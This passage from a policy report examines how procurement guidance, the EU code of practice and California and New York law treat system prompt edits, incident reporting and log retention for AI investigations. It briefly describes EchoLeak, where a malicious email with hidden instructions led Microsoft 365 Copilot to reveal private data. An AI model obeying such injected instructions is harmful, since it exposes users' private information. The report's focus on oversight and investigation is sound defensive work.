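The guidance comes closest to covering prompt changes in a footnote that directs agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a seller adds new "enhancements, features, or components" to the model under contract. A contract could require notice of every prompt edit, but the guidance does not require this, and a reworded sentence in a prompt may not count as a new component. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions in May for applying the guidance to its own purchases. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

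The content of an edit could still break a contract. Developers are not allowed to intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A hidden instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump would seem to violate this rule. If the seller refused to correct it, the agency could end the contract. Sellers have a reason to publish such instructions because judgments that users can readily see are exempt, though publishing them would not make the answers more neutral.

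The safety chapter of the European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) goes further by requiring companies to give the AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of very large-scale harm. The report must include the system prompt. The code is voluntary, but Georgetown University's CSET explains that regulators will presume that a company that follows it complies with the EU's AI Act. Enforcement was due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

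Companies have to update the report if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined their argument that the model's risks are acceptable. Examples in the code include further training, new tools and a material change in how the company builds the model into its products. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company has to finish a new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. Removing a safety rule about weapons from a prompt could plausibly require an update, though the code does not specify whether changing a prompt counts as changing the model. Limiting the length of Claude's messages almost certainly would not require an update.

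For their most capable models, companies must also send an updated report with a list of changes at least every six months, with some exceptions. Prompts can change faster than that, so the reports could miss versions in between. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) counted three updates each to the published prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 by November 2025, about six months after Anthropic released the models.

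The code refers to "the system prompt" as if each model had only one. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that companies must provide the prompts for all their own products that use the model. He points out that Grok 4's chat prompt included an instruction to take a non-partisan view of certain political questions, while its API prompt did not. A regulator who saw only one could misjudge the risk of manipulation. Chan also suggests comparing the submitted prompts with ones that outsiders have extracted, since large differences would be a reason to doubt that the company uses what it submitted. His reading is reasonable, but it is a policy researcher's argument and does not bind the AI Office.

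The code also requires companies to monitor their models after release, including inside their own products. It lists staged access only as an example of a safety measure, so a company can comply without it. After a serious incident, companies have to report the chain of events and analyse the root cause. Most of the failures in the tables don't meet the code's definition of a serious incident, which covers harms such as death, serious injury and major security breaches. The definition also includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so it might cover Grok's antisemitic posts.

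AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the act that California passed in September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The act does not define this phrase, but large developers must describe in their safety policies how they decide when a model has changed enough to count. A company could count a major prompt revision, but the act does not require it to, and the report does not have to include the prompt.

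None of the eight failures would have counted as a "critical safety incident" under California law, either. The term covers catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures or kills someone, certain kinds of deception by a model, and unauthorized changes to a model's weights that lead to injury or death. An unauthorized change to a system prompt that leads to injury or death is not listed, though it could qualify under one of the other headings.

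The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's phrase about substantial modification and its definition of an incident, but gives developers 72 hours to report one, compared with 15 days in California. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a notice from the law firm Wiley.

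These gaps exist partly because the California and New York laws and the EU code mainly address very large harms, and because reporting every minor edit would make the few important ones harder to find. Disclosing a prompt's text would not be enough anyway. Tech Policy Press warns that a regulator who relies on the wording of a prompt may certify only what a developer hopes the model will do, and Bing Chat's rules would have passed such a check.

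### Records for investigators

When a failure does occur, its cause can remain uncertain for years if the right records are missing. Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator needs to explain an incident with an AI agent, a system that can act through tools as well as write answers. Most of the list applies to ordinary chatbots too:

- the complete input to the model, including the system prompt, the user's messages and any web pages or files;
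- the inputs and outputs of every other component, such as rewriters and filters;
- the model's reasoning, its answer and any actions it took, with times and anonymous session numbers;
- the exact versions of the model and the surrounding system, with settings such as temperature;
- a log of changes to the training, the harness and other components.

Logs for each component matter because a fault can occur between the user and the model. They would have shown whether a rewriter added the ethnic terms to Gemini's requests and whether Bing Chat's prompt contained example conversations.

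Ezell and colleagues illustrate the problem with EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public notices do not explain why Copilot followed the instructions or how the fix works. To find out, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the prompts the software built from it, the model's reasoning, and the change log for Microsoft's defences.

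Investigators may also need to rerun the system with the same model version, prompt, harness and settings. Companies will not give these to everyone, so the researchers suggest secure access at the company's offices or through a special API, only for incidents serious enough to justify it. Incident reports could include versions, settings and edited log extracts, while the company keeps the complete records in case an investigator needs them.

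Complete logs contain people's private conversations, so companies also have reasons to delete them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some business customers could arrange for it to keep none. They recommend keeping logs for a limited period by default and extending it when an incident needs investigation or when an agent does risky work, such as handling money. The EU code requires companies to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years.

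A fault can go unnoticed for longer than a company keeps its users' sessions. Anthropic lowered the effort setting in Claude Code on March 4, 2026, and reversed the change on April 7. If it had kept sessions for only 30 days, those from March 4 would have been gone by April 3. The change log takes up far less space than the sessions and contains no conversations, so a company can keep it indefinitely.
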